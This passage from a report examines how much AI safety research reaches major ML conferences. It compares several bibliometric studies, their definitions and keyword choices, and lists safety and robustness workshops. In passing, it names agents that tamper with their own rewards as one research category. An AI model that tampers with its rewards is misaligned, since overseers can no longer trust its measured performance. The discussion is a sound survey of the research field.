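| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | Under 0.1% |
| All other subjects | 446 | 20.4% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training together account for 72 percent of the papers. Twenty-eight papers, or 1.3 percent, cover scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk, the topics closest to the catastrophes described in AI companies' safety policies.

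The figure of 28 understates the amount of research on these dangers. Each paper is counted under only one main subject, so a study in which researchers red-team a model for help with biological weapons may count as red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints, industry reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Laboratories publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards, which are not in the sample. Still, very little research devoted mainly to these dangers reached the main tracks.

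Interpretability and related work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. The number of papers on it rose from six to about eight, but the total number of safety papers grew much faster.

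Some of the growth may come from researchers who changed the kind of model they study. Silva and Oduro classify papers on attacking image classifiers as reliability research and papers on attacking language models as safety research. A researcher who switched from image classifiers to chatbots after 2022 would therefore add to the safety total, even if the methods stayed the same. Silva and Oduro track only safety and ethics over time, so their figures don't show how often this happened.

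### Why the definition decides the answer

Silva and Oduro define safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because companies use similar ones to decide which risks require action. They classify uncertainty estimation and the robustness of narrow models as reliability, so that general improvements do not count as safety. "Safetywashing" raises the same concern. The definition suits their question, but it excludes much of the research on worst cases, such as calibration and certified defenses for image classifiers.

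Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that includes robustness and reliability. It resembles the agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, which makes robustness one of four areas of safety. They wanted to measure how separate the safety and ethics communities are, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one community. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers with their own data:

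| Silva and Oduro's category | Share of the 1,882 papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Of the papers that one team classified as safety research, the other put nearly three quarters in different categories. The general category includes work on cautious reinforcement learning, which Silva and Oduro regard as using "safety" in another sense. Yet many tail-risk researchers want agents that avoid serious accidents. The two teams agreed much more on ethics, where 81.1 percent of Roytburg and Miller's papers kept the same label.

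Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition than Silva and Oduro but found a slightly smaller share of safety papers. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, kept those that matched a list of keywords, and had a language model remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, about 2.8 percent of the starting total, compared with 3.1 percent in Silva and Oduro's study.

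The figure is low partly because the data omit the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, from a year when safety research was growing fast. The choice of keywords also lowers it. The published list includes "out-of-distribution" and "distributional shift" but not "calibration" or "conformal prediction", so a paper on calibration could be excluded before reaching the language model. In a test, the safety keywords caught 68 of 75 known safety papers. But those papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so the list may miss a larger share of safety papers than the test suggests.

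In their review "AI Safety for Everyone" (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh aimed to show that safety research is much broader than the study of existential risk. They searched two databases for AI papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers cited in or citing influential work. They kept 383 of the resulting 2,783 candidates.

The papers fell into eight groups by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as wrong labels and corrupted images. The three smallest covered adversarial attacks, changing distributions and, smallest of all, undesirable behavior, which includes agents that tamper with their own rewards. The ranking partly reflects the search terms, because a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noise.

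The review also excluded papers whose findings apply only to a very specific use. That is sensible for a survey of general methods, but it could exclude a study of how one type of surgical robot injures patients. Because the review started from search results, it cannot show what share of all machine learning research concerns safety.

### The workshop record

Conferences also hold workshops, usually a day of talks and shorter papers on one subject. Silva and Oduro excluded them all, and Roytburg and Miller included only those with papers in the official proceedings. Workshops on reliability go back at least to 2016, when NeurIPS hosted *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. Later examples include:

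- 2019: ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, which covered worst-case robustness and safe exploration. Krakovna (2019), a co-organizer, wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of its main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety.
- June 14, 2019: ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, on unfamiliar inputs, worst-case inputs and calibration. ICML repeated it in 2020 and on July 23, 2021. Thomas Dietterich, the critic of average-case accuracy, was one of the organizers of ICML's 2021 workshop.
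- April 26, 2020: ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020), on security and privacy.
- May 7, 2021: ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, on worst-case attacks and on constraints such as never hitting pedestrians.
- December 9, 2022: NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, which mentioned "long-tail safety risks" in its description.
- 2025: a workshop on distribution shift, adversarial robustness and manipulated data, which NeurIPS (2025) listed as *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*.
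- 2026: *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* at ICLR, on interpretability, robustness and safety.

AAAI hosted a workshop called SafeAI every year from 2019 to 2023. The 2019 workshop, held on January 27, had 22 papers, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) by CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk. The workshop met on February 7, 2020 (University of York) and on February 8 and 9, 2021 (CPS-VO, a site for engineering researchers). The program of SafeAI (2022) begins on February 28. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) summarized the meeting of February 13 and 14, 2023.

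The number of workshops is a poor measure of how much research exists on these subjects. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its December meetings in three cities, and attributed differences in acceptance rates partly to the number of rooms. Adding workshop papers to main-track totals could also count the same research twice. Papers at the 2026 ICLR workshop, for instance, are non-archival, so researchers can usually submit them elsewhere.

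Workshops can also change how researchers describe their work. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), the organizers' announcement, offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for explaining how a paper relates to existential risk. A researcher could compete for the second $50,000 by adding an analysis of existential risk to an existing robustness paper. This may help people think about severe risks, but it makes a paper's stated motivation a less reliable guide to what its experiments measured.

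### Robustness papers without severe tails

Even a perfect count of robustness papers would not measure the amount of research on rare, severe failures. A method for learning from noisy labels, for example, may follow Huber in reducing the influence of the largest losses, which matter most for tail risk.

The posters at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop covered varied topics. Siddhartha Datta and Nigel Shadbolt presented a method to "maximize average accuracy" over many distribution shifts, though a model with high average accuracy can still fail under any one of them.

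Sumyeong Ahn and colleagues tested a method for "long-tailed recognition", where the tail consists of classes with few training images. They used a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. If each class has the same number of test images, a model that gets every image of one class wrong loses one percentage point of accuracy. The tail classes are rare in training, but the score does not count mistakes on them as more severe than other mistakes.

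Other posters did address the critics' concern. Nathan Drenkow and colleagues objected that developers typically optimize models for the average case, which leaves the models vulnerable in rare or difficult conditions. They proposed models that adapt to context, including changes in the level of risk. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate argued that some natural tasks, including ones that call for risk aversion, cannot be expressed as maximizing an ordinary reward. If they are right, a designer who wants a cautious agent may need a different kind of objective rather than a better reward function.

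None of the three counts separates these kinds of work. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8 percent of safety papers used automated metrics, but such a metric can be an average, a worst case or a CVaR. They also found that 11.3 percent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, but their rules exclude papers that mention only catastrophic risk, so this figure doesn't measure interest in severe harm. A count suited to the critics' claim would record whether a paper reports worst-case results and whether it gives more weight to more harmful errors.

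### From papers to products

Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence that anyone uses a paper's methods. Paper counts give equal weight to direct preference optimization, which spread quickly among developers after its publication in 2023, and to each of a hundred defenses against small image changes that might never enter a product.

Few safety papers examine products in use. In Silva and Oduro's data, 0.8 percent draw on deployed systems and 0.4 percent audit a system, compared with 4.8 and 4.9 percent of ethics papers. Safety research may still influence products, because a developer can adopt a method that its inventors tested only on benchmarks. Showing this influence would require connecting research to a change in how a company trains a model or to a decision about its release, and companies often keep the records needed to do so private. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of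 internal tests, which would not appear in any of these counts.
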